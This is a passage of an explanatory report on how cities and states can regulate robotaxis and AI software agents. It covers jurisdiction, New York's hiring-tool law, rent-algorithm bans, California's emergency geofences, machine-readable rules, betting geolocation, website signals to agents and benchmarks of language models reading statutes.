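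Someone would still have to enforce the limit, because a city forbidden to ban robotaxis could use its other powers to much the same effect. A council that may set hours could allow robotaxis only between three and four in the morning, and one that may charge fees could set them too high for any operator to pay. A state could require cities to leave a minimum number of hours open and to base fees on their actual costs. That would limit how strict local rules could be, and residents who don't want robotaxis at all would lose the option of keeping them out.

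## Whether a city's rules can reach software agents

A robotaxi is always on some street, so a city with authority over its streets can find the car and stop it. A software agent has no single location, because its user, the company that runs it, the servers that hold it and the people it affects may be in four different places. An authority in any of those places could claim the right to regulate it.

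### Four links between an agent and a place

Suppose a company in Texas runs an AI agent that sets the rent for a flat in San Francisco. The flat's owner lives in London, and the software runs in a data centre in Virginia.

| Link | Place | What an authority there could try | Why it may not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, whom the agent serves | London | Regulate how the owner uses AI | It has little interest in Californian rents |
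| The deployer, which runs the agent | Texas | License or fine the company | The company can move, and the tenants it affects live elsewhere |
| The servers | Virginia | Restrict the data centre | The company can use another data centre |
| The effects | San Francisco | Limit how anyone sets rents in the city | The owner and the company are both elsewhere |

San Francisco has the strongest reason to act because the tenant lives there. The location of the servers is the weakest basis for a city's authority, since the company could move its software to Oregon overnight and neither the owner nor the tenant would notice.

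To enforce its rule, a city also needs a person or property that a court can act against. Here it has the flat, which the owner can't move out of California and a court there can order sold to pay a judgment. If the same company's agent gave the tenant bad advice about a debt, the harm would be just as local, but the company might own nothing in California. The tenant could probably still sue there if the company had sought customers in the state, and Texas courts would generally have to honour the judgment. Enforcing the rule against a company in another country could be much harder.

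### Johnson and Post against Goldsmith

Lawyers debated a similar question when the web was new. Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law And Borders*, argued that computer networks made laws based on geography less feasible and less legitimate. In the physical world, they reasoned, a border roughly marks how far a government can enforce its rules, where most effects of local conduct fall, and whose consent the government has. They added that proper boundaries have signposts that warn people of different rules on the other side. Someone who opens a web page passes no signpost, and the page is equally available everywhere. They concluded that cyberspace needed its own law and institutions.

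Goldsmith (1998), in *Against Cyberanarchy*, replied with the example of Digitalbook.com, an imaginary Seattle company that sells *Lady Chatterley's Lover* online to readers in every country, including Singapore, which in the example treats the book as criminal pornography. Goldsmith saw this as an old problem, because people had long sent goods, money and pollution across borders, and governments had regulated the harm that arrived. In practice, a government could enforce its rules only against people with a presence or assets in its territory, so the Seattle company had little to fear from Singapore if it had neither there.

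Goldsmith also accused the sceptics of confusing default laws, which people can replace by contract, with mandatory laws, which they can't. In the rent example, the owner and the company can agree that Texas law governs the company's fees, but they can't exempt the flat from San Francisco's tenant protections.

*Against “Against Cyberanarchy”* (Post, 2002) replied that scale matters, because a world in which nearly every transaction crosses a border is different from one in which few do. This objection is stronger against city rules than national ones because there are so many more cities. But it mainly concerns the burden of following many rules, and doesn't show that San Francisco lacks legitimate authority to regulate the rent of a flat in San Francisco.

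Whether Johnson and Post's point about notice applies depends on the agent. A chatbot that answers a stranger's question may have no information about which city the stranger is in. An agent that sets rents needs the flat's address, so its deployer has as much notice as a signpost could give.

### The Yahoo case

A French judge tested these ideas in 2000. Two groups, one against racism and one representing Jewish students, had sued Yahoo because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. Displaying such objects was a crime in France. In May the judge ordered Yahoo to block access to these auctions from France. Yahoo objected that its servers and most of its customers were in the United States, and that it had no technical way to comply.

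The judge asked three experts whether Yahoo could tell which visitors were French. They relied mainly on IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, because each access provider assigns addresses from its own stock. According to the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), the trade association of French providers told the experts that 20.57 percent of its members' connections used addresses that did not look French. Those members served 87 percent of home users, which implies that Yahoo could identify about 69 percent of French users (0.79 × 0.87), close to the experts' estimate of 70 percent. Many of the rest used AOL, whose French customers appeared to be in Virginia.

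Two of the experts thought Yahoo could raise its success rate to nearly 90 percent by asking visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality. Vinton Cerf, the third expert and one of the internet's designers, objected that people could lie and that some users considered such questions an invasion of privacy. But he accepted the 70 percent estimate at the hearing.

On 20 November the judge gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day of delay. The judge accepted imperfect filtering, partly because Yahoo already showed French advertisements to visitors it took to be French, so it could hardly claim not to know where they were. The judge also told Yahoo to check delivery addresses, since a buyer who disguises their connection must still say where to send the parcel.

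Yahoo banned most Nazi items from its auctions in early 2001, while asking American courts to declare the French order unenforceable. The case file kept by EFF, a digital rights group, shows that a federal court agreed with Yahoo that November, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2004 because the lower court had no jurisdiction over the French groups. American courts never made a final ruling on whether France could collect the penalty.

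The estimate that decided the case was about a country, and it is harder to tell San Francisco from Oakland by IP address than France from Belgium. A city therefore has even more reason to rely on delivery, billing and property addresses.

### The constitutional limit on local rules

The Constitution also limits how an American city's rules can affect trade between states. It gives Congress power over that trade, and courts have long inferred that states and cities may not discriminate against it or burden it unduly, even where Congress has made no rule. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause. In 1997 a federal judge used it to block a New York law on online material harmful to minors, partly because the judge thought the internet, like the railways, needed consistent national rules.

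In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court made such challenges harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would have to pay for most of the changes. The justices agreed that large practical effects outside a state do not automatically make its law invalid, but they split 5–4 in ruling against the pork producers.

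A company can still defeat a local rule if the rule favours local businesses over outsiders, or if it directly controls deals with no connection to the place. It can also try to show that the rule's burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, although the justices in the pork case disagreed about how courts should compare the two. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order against a Minnesota law on drug prices because the law reached sales made entirely outside the state.

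San Francisco's rules on rent would probably survive a legal challenge. They apply equally to local and Texan companies and cover only flats in the city, and a company can comply by changing a setting for those addresses. A rule about how the Texas company trains its model would be easier to challenge, because it could change the product for customers everywhere. But California's pork rule was upheld even though it changed farms in Iowa, so that effect alone would not make the rule invalid. A city that tried to control the rents its residents charge for flats in Dallas would very likely lose.

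No court seems to have decided since 2023 whether a city rule on AI agents burdens interstate trade too heavily. The best-known lawsuit against a city's AI rule, RealPage's suit against Berkeley, relied on free speech and fair notice.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

Employers have had to follow the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) since July 2023. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

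The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. A federal rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. New York's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply with the law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

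The law covers employers in the city, including for remote jobs that report mainly to an office there, regardless of where the servers are. But most employers lease these tools from vendors, many of them based elsewhere, and the law places no duties on the vendors. As a result, auditors often lack access to the training data they need.

About five months after the law took effect, 155 students acted as job seekers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and searched the websites of 391 employers for evidence of compliance. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 percent).

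The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a tool. Others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which an employer can often arrange by giving the tool's score no more weight than any other factor. Two companies can therefore use the same software when only one has to audit it. Outsiders can confirm that some employers comply but cannot identify those that don't, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results kept them private.

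An employer may also have a good financial reason to stay silent. At $1,500 a day, a year's penalty for one violation comes to $547,500. A published audit that revealed discrimination could lead to much more expensive lawsuits.

The state comptroller later found that the city was enforcing the law badly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. The department relied on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline never reached the department. It also had not consulted the city's own technology office about possible violations. 100 Percent Bronx's *New Yorkers Deserve a Transparent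 Hiring Process* (2025), which reposts the comptroller's summary, adds that the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing.

New York could easily reach these employers, which have offices and staff in the city, but it failed to find out which of them were using the software. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations and, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), has gained money, staff and a research and data analysis division.

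### City bans on rent-setting algorithms

Cities have gone further with software that sets rents. RealPage, a Texas company, sells the best-known product. Critics say such software uses private data from competing landlords to recommend rents to all of them, so they can raise prices together without meeting.

Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) lists bans on some rent-pricing software in 13 cities and one county. The earliest, San Francisco's, took effect in October 2024, and the latest, in Rockville, Maryland, will take effect in January 2027. San Francisco prohibits landlords from using software that analyses competitors' non-public data to advise on rents or occupancy. A tenant can sue for up to $1,000 per violation, and each month of use in each flat may count separately. A landlord who used the software for 200 flats over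 a year could face penalties of up to $2.4 million.

In July and August 2026, tenants used these laws to sue large landlords and property managers in San Francisco, San Diego and Philadelphia, and the city of Providence brought its own case. Tenants in Seattle also sued RealPage itself, which will test whether a city's ban can reach an out-of-state supplier. None of these suits seems to have reached judgment yet. Landlords may have a defense if they can show they turned off the prohibited functions before a ban took effect, since software companies have changed their products under pressure from antitrust cases. They may also argue that the cities had no authority to pass the bans.

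Berkeley's ban on coordinated pricing algorithms explicitly covers suppliers. It prohibits anyone from acting to "sell, license, or otherwise provide" such an algorithm to landlords in the city, as quoted in JD Supra's *RealPage Opens New Front in Algorithmic Pricing Challenges*. The City of Berkeley (2025) said it did not want to wait for antitrust cases that might take years. RealPage sued in April 2025, arguing that its rent recommendations were speech and that the ordinance was too vague to give fair notice.

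The judge declined to immediately block the ban. The judge said that the First Amendment would not protect the software if landlords used it to fix prices, Miller reported in *RealPage fails to convince US judge* (2025). But the judge wanted to know more about how the product worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *RealPage Unlikely to Halt City of Berkeley’s AI Rent Pricing Ban* (2025). Berkeley then postponed its ban, which took effect in January 2026. RealPage dropped the case that month and cannot bring the same claims again, so the court never fully decided whether a rent recommendation counts as protected speech.

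A company whose software only advises landlords has a plausible claim that a city rule on the software restricts speech. The claim seems weaker if the software is an AI agent that sets the rent and signs the lease itself, because the city can describe the rule as a limit on conduct.

Nagaram argued in *RealPage Claims Berkeley Ban on Algorithmic Rent-Setting Violated Its Free Speech* that the lawsuit was discouraging other governments from passing similar laws. If so, the effect did not last. Eleven of the other 13 bans Morgan Lewis lists have start dates after RealPage sued, although some councils may have voted earlier.

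San Francisco's ordinance would apply to the Texas company's agent only if the agent used competitors' private data. It would not stop an agent that used public listings and the flat's own history from setting the rent, even very aggressively. Definitions differ between cities, and Morgan Lewis warns landlords not to assume that software that satisfies a federal antitrust settlement also satisfies every ordinance.

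### Rules written for AI agents

No city or county seems to have a rule in force written specifically for AI agents used by private parties. New York City has come closest, with a proposed rule on automated customer service in October 2026 that the mayor's office calls the first of its kind in the country. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that companies would have to disclose their use of chatbots, let customers talk to a person and provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner". Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* notes that the rule would also cover old-fashioned phone menus, so it is not specific to AI agents.

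The rule could nonetheless cover an agent that handles complaints or refunds. Samuel Levine, the commissioner who proposed it, said that companies had hidden behind technology to ignore customers' complaints and obstruct refunds. The city's consumer law already forbids deceptive practices in the sale, lease or rental of consumer goods and services. If an agent misled consumers about a fee, the city could act against its deployer without a new rule on AI. WilmerHale says that the department takes a broad view of its jurisdiction. The firm advises companies that serve New York consumers to check their exposure, even if they have no offices there.

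New York's council has also passed a ban on personalised pricing and is considering a group of AI bills. AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026) describes one proposal as a city permit system for every AI tool sold in New York and argues that it would hit startups hardest. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that the bills define "AI model" and "chatbot" so broadly that they could cover routine office software. The objection has some force. Although a hiring law is ineffective if it covers too few tools, a permit law covering every tool would overwhelm a department that recently struggled to review 32 audits.

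In November the council of Bloomington, Indiana, approved restrictions on artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and sent them to the mayor (Inside INdiana Business' *Bloomington council approves restrictions on hypothetical artificial superintelligence* (2026)). Other recent proposals cover only a city government's own use of AI and would not bind private parties such as landlords. *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use* (Cortez, 2026) describes a Massachusetts draft that would ban AI-written police reports, and *Portland City Council to Weigh Year-Long Moratorium on New AI Tools* (Focal News, 2026) covers a proposed pause on the city's AI contracts.

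### Which agents a city can reach

A city can most easily enforce its rules on an agent whose work concerns something fixed in the city, such as a flat, a shop or a job at a local office. The deployer then knows which city's rules may apply, and the owner or employer usually has property there that a court can seize. Otherwise, the city must rely on the deployer having a local presence or on knowing where the user is.

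| Kind of agent | Best link to the city | How strong the hold is |
|---|---|---|
| Sets rents or lets flats | The flat | Strong, for the owner and probably for the company that runs the agent |
| Screens job applicants | The employer's local office | Strong for the employer, weak for a distant software vendor |
| Handles customer service | The customer's billing or delivery address | Fairly strong if the company has staff or property in the city |
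| Trades shares for a resident | The account holder's address | Weak, since the trade happens elsewhere and national regulators govern it |
| Gives general advice or companionship | The user's location, if the agent knows it | Weak, especially for a free service run from abroad |

A city's power over software agents depends on the state, which can usually take that power away. Cities can also enforce rules about how software is used more easily than rules about how it is designed. San Francisco can forbid a landlord to use certain data for a local flat and check whether the landlord has obeyed, but it would be much harder for the city to check how a company in Texas trained its model.

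Someone must also be able to detect a breach and have a reason to act on it. Job applicants in New York rarely know that software has rejected them, and Local Law 144 gives them no right to sue. Tenants have had more success in bringing cases because the antitrust suits had already produced evidence about which landlords used the software, and many of the ordinances let tenants claim damages. A city that wanted to regulate software agents used in renting out homes could require landlords to register them and let tenants sue landlords who break the rules.

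San Francisco could apply such a law to the flat whose owner lives in London. If the Texas company refused to cooperate, the city could still forbid the owner from charging a rent set by an unregistered agent.

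## How an agent can find out which local rules apply

If the Texas company that sets the rent for a San Francisco flat wants to obey the city's rules, it has to find out where the flat is and which authorities regulate its rent, get the current text of their rules, and check that the text is genuine and in force. A robotaxi company needs the same kind of information about every street its cars use, and may need it within minutes during a fire.

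### Where each step can fail

| Step | How it can fail for a robotaxi | How it can fail for an agent that lets flats |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the relevant location | Tall buildings reflect satellite signals and shift the car's apparent position | The postal address names the wrong city |
| Find the authority | A city, a port, a park service and a state may control neighbouring roads | City, county and state may all regulate the same letting |
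| Obtain the current rule | A crew closes a lane before anyone updates the map | The online code is months behind the council |
| Check that the rule is genuine and in force | Someone sends a false closure | A mayor vetoes an ordinance after the news reports that it has passed |

An agent can get the location wrong even for a flat, which doesn't move. People address mail for East Los Angeles to "Los Angeles", although the area lies outside the city limits and the county governs it directly. An agent that took the city from the postal address would therefore apply the wrong rent rules. A map of legal boundaries prevents this mistake if the agent has access to one.

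Finding the authority is harder in the United States than in most countries. The US has about 90,000 local governments, including school districts and the special districts that run services such as ports and transit. Most will never make a rule about AI agents, but a deployer can't tell which governments have made one without looking.

Even an easily found copy of a law may be out of date. FindLaw, a free legal website, has a copy of the California statute on emergency messages to robotaxis. It is marked as current on 1 January 2025, eighteen months before the statute took effect, and has a notice advising readers to check with the legislature before relying on it. A lawyer would know to check, but software that collects legal text in bulk may copy the statute without the notice.

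In Minneapolis, for example, an agent that skipped the last step and read only about the council's vote for human monitors would have missed the mayor's veto.

### Emergency geofences in California

Since 1 July 2026, section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code has let an "emergency response official" send a robotaxi company a message directing its cars to leave or avoid an area. The statute's open-ended list of such officials includes police officers, first responders and emergency dispatchers. The emergency must be sudden and unexpected, and demand immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services.

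The message has to identify a place and give an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. The official can extend the duration later. The statute lets the official identify the location by street address, junction, coordinates or any other customary method, and send the message by any commonly available means of communication. This makes the system easy for a dispatcher to use, but it can leave the company unsure how large an area to avoid, since a message that gives only a junction doesn't specify how many blocks around it to close.

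The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's rules on testing, uses the term "avoidance area" for the area specified in the message. The California DMV (2025) first proposed a stricter definition in a draft for public comment. It prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency that sent the message allowed them back. Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute, and the DMV agreed. Under the final definition, the company must direct its cars to stay away for the initial duration or any extension.

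If a busy official forgot about the message, the draft would have kept the street closed to robotaxis after the fire was out. The final rule may let them back in while firefighters are still at work, which is more dangerous, though a company could reduce that risk by asking the official, shortly before the closure ends, whether to extend it.

Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area, but the statute sets no deadline for the cars to be gone. A car travelling at 25 miles an hour covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, enough to cross most fire scenes before the company has to issue the direction.

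When the California DMV announced its new rules in April 2026, it described a stricter duty. It said that cars already inside the zone must exit, no others may enter, and violations could lead to a permit being restricted or suspended. A company that sends the direction after one minute has met the two-minute deadline, even if one of its cars has stalled and is blocking a fire engine. The state has since moved closer to regulating the result. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports a new rule that penalises companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

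A local agency also has to prepare before it can use the system. Once an official gives notice that the agency wants to send these messages, a company has 30 business days to supply the information needed to begin. An agency that gave notice on 1 July could have waited until mid-August, weeks after Waymo's cars got stuck at the city's fireworks on 4 July. Small fire departments that have never dealt with robotaxis are the least likely to have given notice, and a company's cars may reach their streets with little warning.

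The statute does not specify how a company should tell a real message from a false one. A thief might send a false message to keep camera-equipped cars away from a street, and a prankster might send one to clear a neighbourhood of robotaxis. The company could call the sender back on a number it already has, but that would use up some of the two minutes. A digital signature would be faster. The fire department would sign each message with a secret key, and the company's software would check the signature against a public key stored in advance. This would prove that someone with the department's key had sent the message, but not that the emergency was real or that the sender had typed the right street.

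The channel can also fail at the company's end, as Waymo's hotline did during San Francisco's blackout. Sending a geofencing message to the same overloaded staff would do little good, so companies need a way to receive these messages that does not depend on someone answering a phone.

### The Fleet Week geofence

No public count of emergency geofencing messages seems to exist, so it is hard to say how often officials have used the statute. The best-documented robotaxi geofence since July was for a planned event, San Francisco's Fleet Week in October 2026, which features an air show and visiting navy ships. According to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*, the city restricted the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox in a large part of the Marina District, along the Embarcadero and throughout the Presidio. The city had never done this for Fleet Week before, but such restrictions were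 already common for other big events, such as the Outside Lands music festival.

The emergency statute fits Fleet Week poorly, because an air show with a published schedule is not a sudden and unexpected occurrence. The geofence probably depended on the companies' cooperation. San Francisco can get that cooperation without a new law, since Waymo also wanted to avoid a repeat of what happened in July. A smaller city, or one that had been less welcoming to the company, might have more trouble getting it.

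News reports differed on what the geofence prohibited. Barmann (2026) reported in *Tuesday Morning Topline* that Waymo could not pick up or drop off passengers north of Lombard Street in the Marina or north of Francisco Street near Fisherman's Wharf, and that much of the Embarcadero would also be off limits. KQED described a restriction on operating in these areas. A ban on pickups and drop-offs would let a car carry a passenger through that part of the Marina without stopping, but a ban on operating would not. The companies presumably had more exact instructions, but an agent that relied on public reports would have had to guess which restriction applied.

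Federal agencies manage the Presidio, a former army base, so a geofence covering all of it extends from the city's streets to roads that the city does not control.

### Mullin's bill in Congress

The *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (H.R. 10033), which Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would create a similar process for the whole country. It would let any first responder, or any other federal, state, tribal or local agency, issue a "geofence notice" for up to 72 hours. The agency could reissue the notice if the hazard continued. San Francisco's mayor and San Diego's city council both support the bill.

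| | California's statute | The federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who may send the message | Emergency response officials | First responders and any government agency |
| Reason | A sudden, unexpected emergency | An emergency, a disaster or another safety hazard |
| Duration | Set by the official, who can extend it | Up to 72 hours, renewable |
| When the two minutes start | When the company receives the message | When the agency issues it |
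| What the company must do | Direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area | Comply, though cars may drive in order to leave |

The bill is stricter in two ways. A company would have to comply within the two minutes rather than just give the order, and the two minutes would start whether or not the company had seen the notice. If a network fault delayed a notice by three minutes, the company would be in breach before it knew the notice existed. A car in the middle of a large area can't get out in two minutes, so the bill lets cars drive in the area if they are only leaving it.

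The phrase "other safety hazard" might cover a crowded air show, which would give cities a firmer basis for geofences like the one at Fleet Week. An agency that dislikes robotaxis might also use the phrase to declare a hazard downtown and renew the notice every three days. The notice has to concern safety, and a company could challenge one that didn't, but the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals.

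Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the US transportation secretary would have to set out how agencies issue notices and how companies receive them. A single national process could solve the problem of false messages if the secretary required signatures or a secure portal. Companies also wouldn't have to arrange a separate channel with every fire department.

In KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*, Waymo said it supported efforts to standardise how developers work with first responders, but it did not endorse every clause of the bill. The bill provides no money to train local agencies, which Mullin acknowledged. Its prospects are uncertain, and PRIA's bill-tracking page, *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act*, listed no cosponsors in late August.

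### How much room to leave at a boundary

A car that has received a geofence still has to stay on the right side of it, although it never knows its position perfectly and takes time to react. A careful company therefore keeps its cars some distance inside the line. If position errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the car moves at speed *v*, and the system needs *t* seconds to respond, the margin is

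*m* = *zσ* + *vt*

Here *z* depends on how sure the company wants to be. For 99.9 percent confidence that the car has not crossed the line, *z* is 3.09. With an error of 5 metres, a speed of 11.2 metres a second and a delay of 2 seconds,

*m* = 3.09 × 5 + 11.2 × 2 = 15.5 + 22.4 ≈ 38 metres

A margin of that size hardly matters at the edge of a city, but it can take up most of a small zone. Suppose a city allows delivery robots in a square 200 metres on each side. If the robots had to stay 38 metres from every edge, they could use only the middle 124 metres in each direction, or about 38 percent of the area. Slower robots would need a smaller margin, about 18 metres at 1.5 metres a second.

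Real position errors only roughly follow a normal distribution. Among tall buildings, satellite signals bounce off walls and can put a receiver on the wrong street, and such errors are more common than the formula implies. Robotaxis mostly avoid the problem by matching sensor data to a detailed map, which can locate them to within a few centimetres. Their margin comes almost entirely from the delay, and they need almost no margin for a permanent boundary, because the car can plan a route that never approaches it. The delay matters most for a sudden closure, when the car may not learn of the boundary until it is almost there.

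A city can make it easier for agents to tell which rules apply by drawing boundaries along the backs of buildings instead of down the middle of streets. A boundary down the middle of a north-south street puts northbound cars under one rule and southbound cars under another.

### Rules published as data

An authority can remove much of the guesswork by publishing a machine-readable rule, which software can apply without interpreting legal prose. The best-known format for city streets is the Mobility Data Specification, which Los Angeles developed in 2018 to manage rental scooters. The city publishes its zones as shapes on a map and its rules as a separate file that refers to them. A simplified rule for an invented Sunday market might look like this:

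```
{
  "name": "No scooters in the Sunday market",
  "rule_type": "count",
  "geographies": ["market-square"],
  "maximum": 0,
  "days": ["sun"],
  "start_time": "07:00:00",
  "end_time": "14:00:00"
}
```

The rule sets a limit of zero scooters in Market Square between seven and two on Sundays. A scooter company's software can read the file and stop customers from ending a ride there during those hours. Cities replace published rules instead of editing them, and each new rule names the one it replaces, so a company can tell whether a rule is still in force and which rule applied on any past date. Newer versions of the format also cover delivery robots and passenger services, including taxis.

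The file binds a scooter company only if the company's city permit requires it to follow the published rules. In a state that bars cities from requiring such permits for robotaxis, Waymo could ignore any file a city published.

Britain is starting from the law instead. Councils there close roads, ban turns and set many speed limits through traffic regulation orders, which have traditionally been written documents with maps attached. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary require authorities in England to send information about these orders to the government in digital form. A self-driving car could then get the rules for any English road from one place. The original order would still be legally binding, so companies would need protection from errors in the digital version, like the protection the American tax states give sellers.

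Roadworks change too quickly for either approach to handle alone. In the United States, highway agencies can publish where and when they are closing lanes in a common format called the Work Zone Data Exchange. Each entry can record whether someone has confirmed that the work has begun, which is useful because crews start late, finish early and move their cones. The federal government promotes the format, but agencies don't have to use it. The data also only describes the closure, and drivers have to obey the cones and signs on the road. A robotaxi company can use the data to anticipate a closure near Burlingame on a given night, but its cars still have to recognise the cones.

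Drone pilots can ask for permission instead of looking up a rule. Near American airports, they generally need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly below 400 feet. The FAA has divided this airspace into small squares and set a maximum height in each for flights it can approve without further study. Under the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC), a pilot enters a place, time and height into an app from an approved company. If the height is within the square's limit, the answer usually arrives in seconds. Requests to fly higher go to air traffic staff.

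With this design, the pilot does not have to find the authority, interpret its rule or wonder whether the answer is genuine, because the app connects directly to the FAA. A system that grants permission car by car could also help a city that wants no more than 50 robotaxis on its waterfront on a busy evening, because it could count the cars from every company. A published file can state the cap, but a company reading it wouldn't know how many cars its competitors had sent.

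But LAANC is simple largely because a single national agency controls the airspace. A pilot with LAANC permission must still check for temporary flight restrictions, and a city may forbid take-offs from its own parks even when the pilot has federal permission to fly over them.

The bodies that run these systems have published the following figures, which may be slightly out of date:

| System | Adoption | What makes its contents binding |
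|---|---|---|
| Mobility Data Specification | More than 200 cities and public agencies | The company's permit |
| England's digital traffic orders | About 150 local highway authorities could come under a duty to supply data | The traffic order itself |
| Work Zone Data Exchange | A few dozen feeds, many from state agencies | Nothing in the feed; signs and cones bind drivers |
| LAANC | More than 700 airports | Federal aviation law |

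Two hundred cities is a good start for a format that began with scooters, but it is still a small share of the world's cities. None of these systems covers an AI letting agent, though the zones and hours in a scooter rule would be easy to adapt for limits such as "no messages to tenants after 9 p.m."

### How betting companies locate a customer

Software can also establish a person's location well enough to satisfy a strict regulator. About 30 American states allow sports betting by phone, and they generally require bettors to be in the state when they place the bet, wherever they live. A New Yorker visiting New Jersey, for example, can bet there.

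Betting companies usually buy the location check from a specialist, such as GeoComply, the best known. The app combines the phone's satellite position with nearby Wi-Fi networks, mobile masts and the internet address. It also looks for signs of deception, such as a program that fakes the phone's position, a private network that disguises the phone's internet address, or remote-control software that would let someone in Texas operate a phone in New Jersey. The company refuses the bet if the evidence conflicts or if the margin of error around the phone's position crosses the state line. It repeats the check during a session, and more often when the customer is close to a border.

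The method is much more accurate than the internet addresses that the experts relied on in the Yahoo case. GeoComply counted more than 100 million checks over the weekend of the 2023 Super Bowl. When New Jersey opened online gambling in 2013, the checks at first turned away many customers who were inside the state, because they left a cautious margin at the border.

Unlike other software agents, betting services need a state licence, so they have a strong reason to pay for good location checks. Their customers also accept being tracked because they want to bet. Someone who asks a free chatbot about their debts has less reason to share a precise location and may have good reasons to hide it. For such services, asking users which city they live in may be good enough, since someone who wants correct advice about eviction has little reason to lie.

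An AI agent that placed bets for its user from a data centre would probably fail these checks even if the user were in New Jersey and could legally bet there, because the checks treat remote control as a sign of cheating. A regulator that wanted to allow such agents would have to decide whose location counts.

Which local rules apply is a question of law more than of measurement, as Florida's agreement with the Seminole Tribe shows. Under the agreement, which a federal appeals court let stand in 2023, a bet counts as placed at the tribe's servers on its own land, even if the bettor is elsewhere in Florida. An agent could not work this out from the position of the bettor's phone, however precisely it was measured. A server's location is usually the weakest reason for an authority to regulate an agent, but a law can make it the decisive one.

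### Signals that websites give

Software agents do much of their work on other people's websites, and website owners have ways to tell automated visitors what they want. The oldest is robots.txt, a text file at a standard address on the site that lists which pages automated programs should not fetch. The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in 2022. The standard states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization", which means that a program can read the file and still fetch a forbidden page.

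It is also unclear whether robots.txt applies to AI agents. The standard concerns crawlers, which visit large numbers of pages automatically. An agent that opens one page because its user asked is more like a browser. Google tells website owners that its tools generally ignore robots.txt when a user has requested the page.

In 2025 the IETF set up a working group on AI preferences. Its drafts would let website owners say how others may use their content, for instance that a search engine may list a page but an AI developer may not train a model on it. This goes further than robots.txt, which deals only with fetching the page. But the drafts still cover only the use of text and pictures, and not actions such as filling in forms and making bookings, which an agent that rents out flats would take.

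In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2025), Marro and colleagues proposed a file, agent-permissions.json, that lets website owners specify what agents may do. They noted that owners who have no way to do this tend to block all agents, including tools that help disabled people. With the file, a property site could let agents read listings and request viewings but not submit applications. The site could also direct agents to a separate interface built for software. The convention is voluntary, and its value depends on how many sites and developers adopt it.

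These signals are not binding merely because a website publishes them, but other laws can give them force. Under the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, companies may generally copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has appropriately reserved that right, such as by machine-readable means. A robots.txt file may therefore have a legal effect in France that it lacks in Texas. Developers who sign the Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to obeying robots.txt when they collect training data. In the United States, website owners have relied more on contracts and on laws against unauthorised access to computers. For example, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped through customers' Amazon accounts.

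An agent may need permission from both a website's owner and the local government. A property site in San Francisco might allow letting agents of every kind, but that can't exempt a landlord from the city's ban on certain rent-setting software. If every city published its rules for AI agents in one format at the same place on its official website, an agent could find them as easily as a crawler finds robots.txt. A .gov address would help agents recognise a genuine file, because only verified government bodies can register one. American cities can use these addresses, but many small towns still use others.

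### Whether a language model can read the local code

These formats would matter less if an agent could read the ordinary legal text instead. Modern language models read legal prose fluently, but it is harder to know how often they find every relevant provision and interpret it correctly.

In *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025), Hariri and Ho built LaborBench, an early test of how well language models answer questions about state laws. Every year, lawyers at the US Department of Labor compare the states' unemployment insurance laws on about 100 points, such as who qualifies and for how long. The work takes them six months and fills 200 pages of tables. Hariri and Ho turned the tables into questions, gave language models a searchable collection of state statutes and regulations, and compared the models' answers with the lawyers'. The models were useful for preliminary research but not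 accurate enough to do the whole job. On yes-or-no questions, a standard system that answered from retrieved passages of law was right about 70 percent of the time.

That result is now history, because the models have improved a great deal and so have the systems around them. Afane, Hariri and colleagues returned to the same questions in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026). They tried STARA, a research tool designed for statutes, and two commercial products:

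| System | Agreement with the Labor Department's lawyers |
|---|---|
| Standard retrieval system, from the earlier study | 70 percent |
| STARA | 83 percent |
| Lexis+ AI | 64 percent |
| Westlaw AI | 58 percent |

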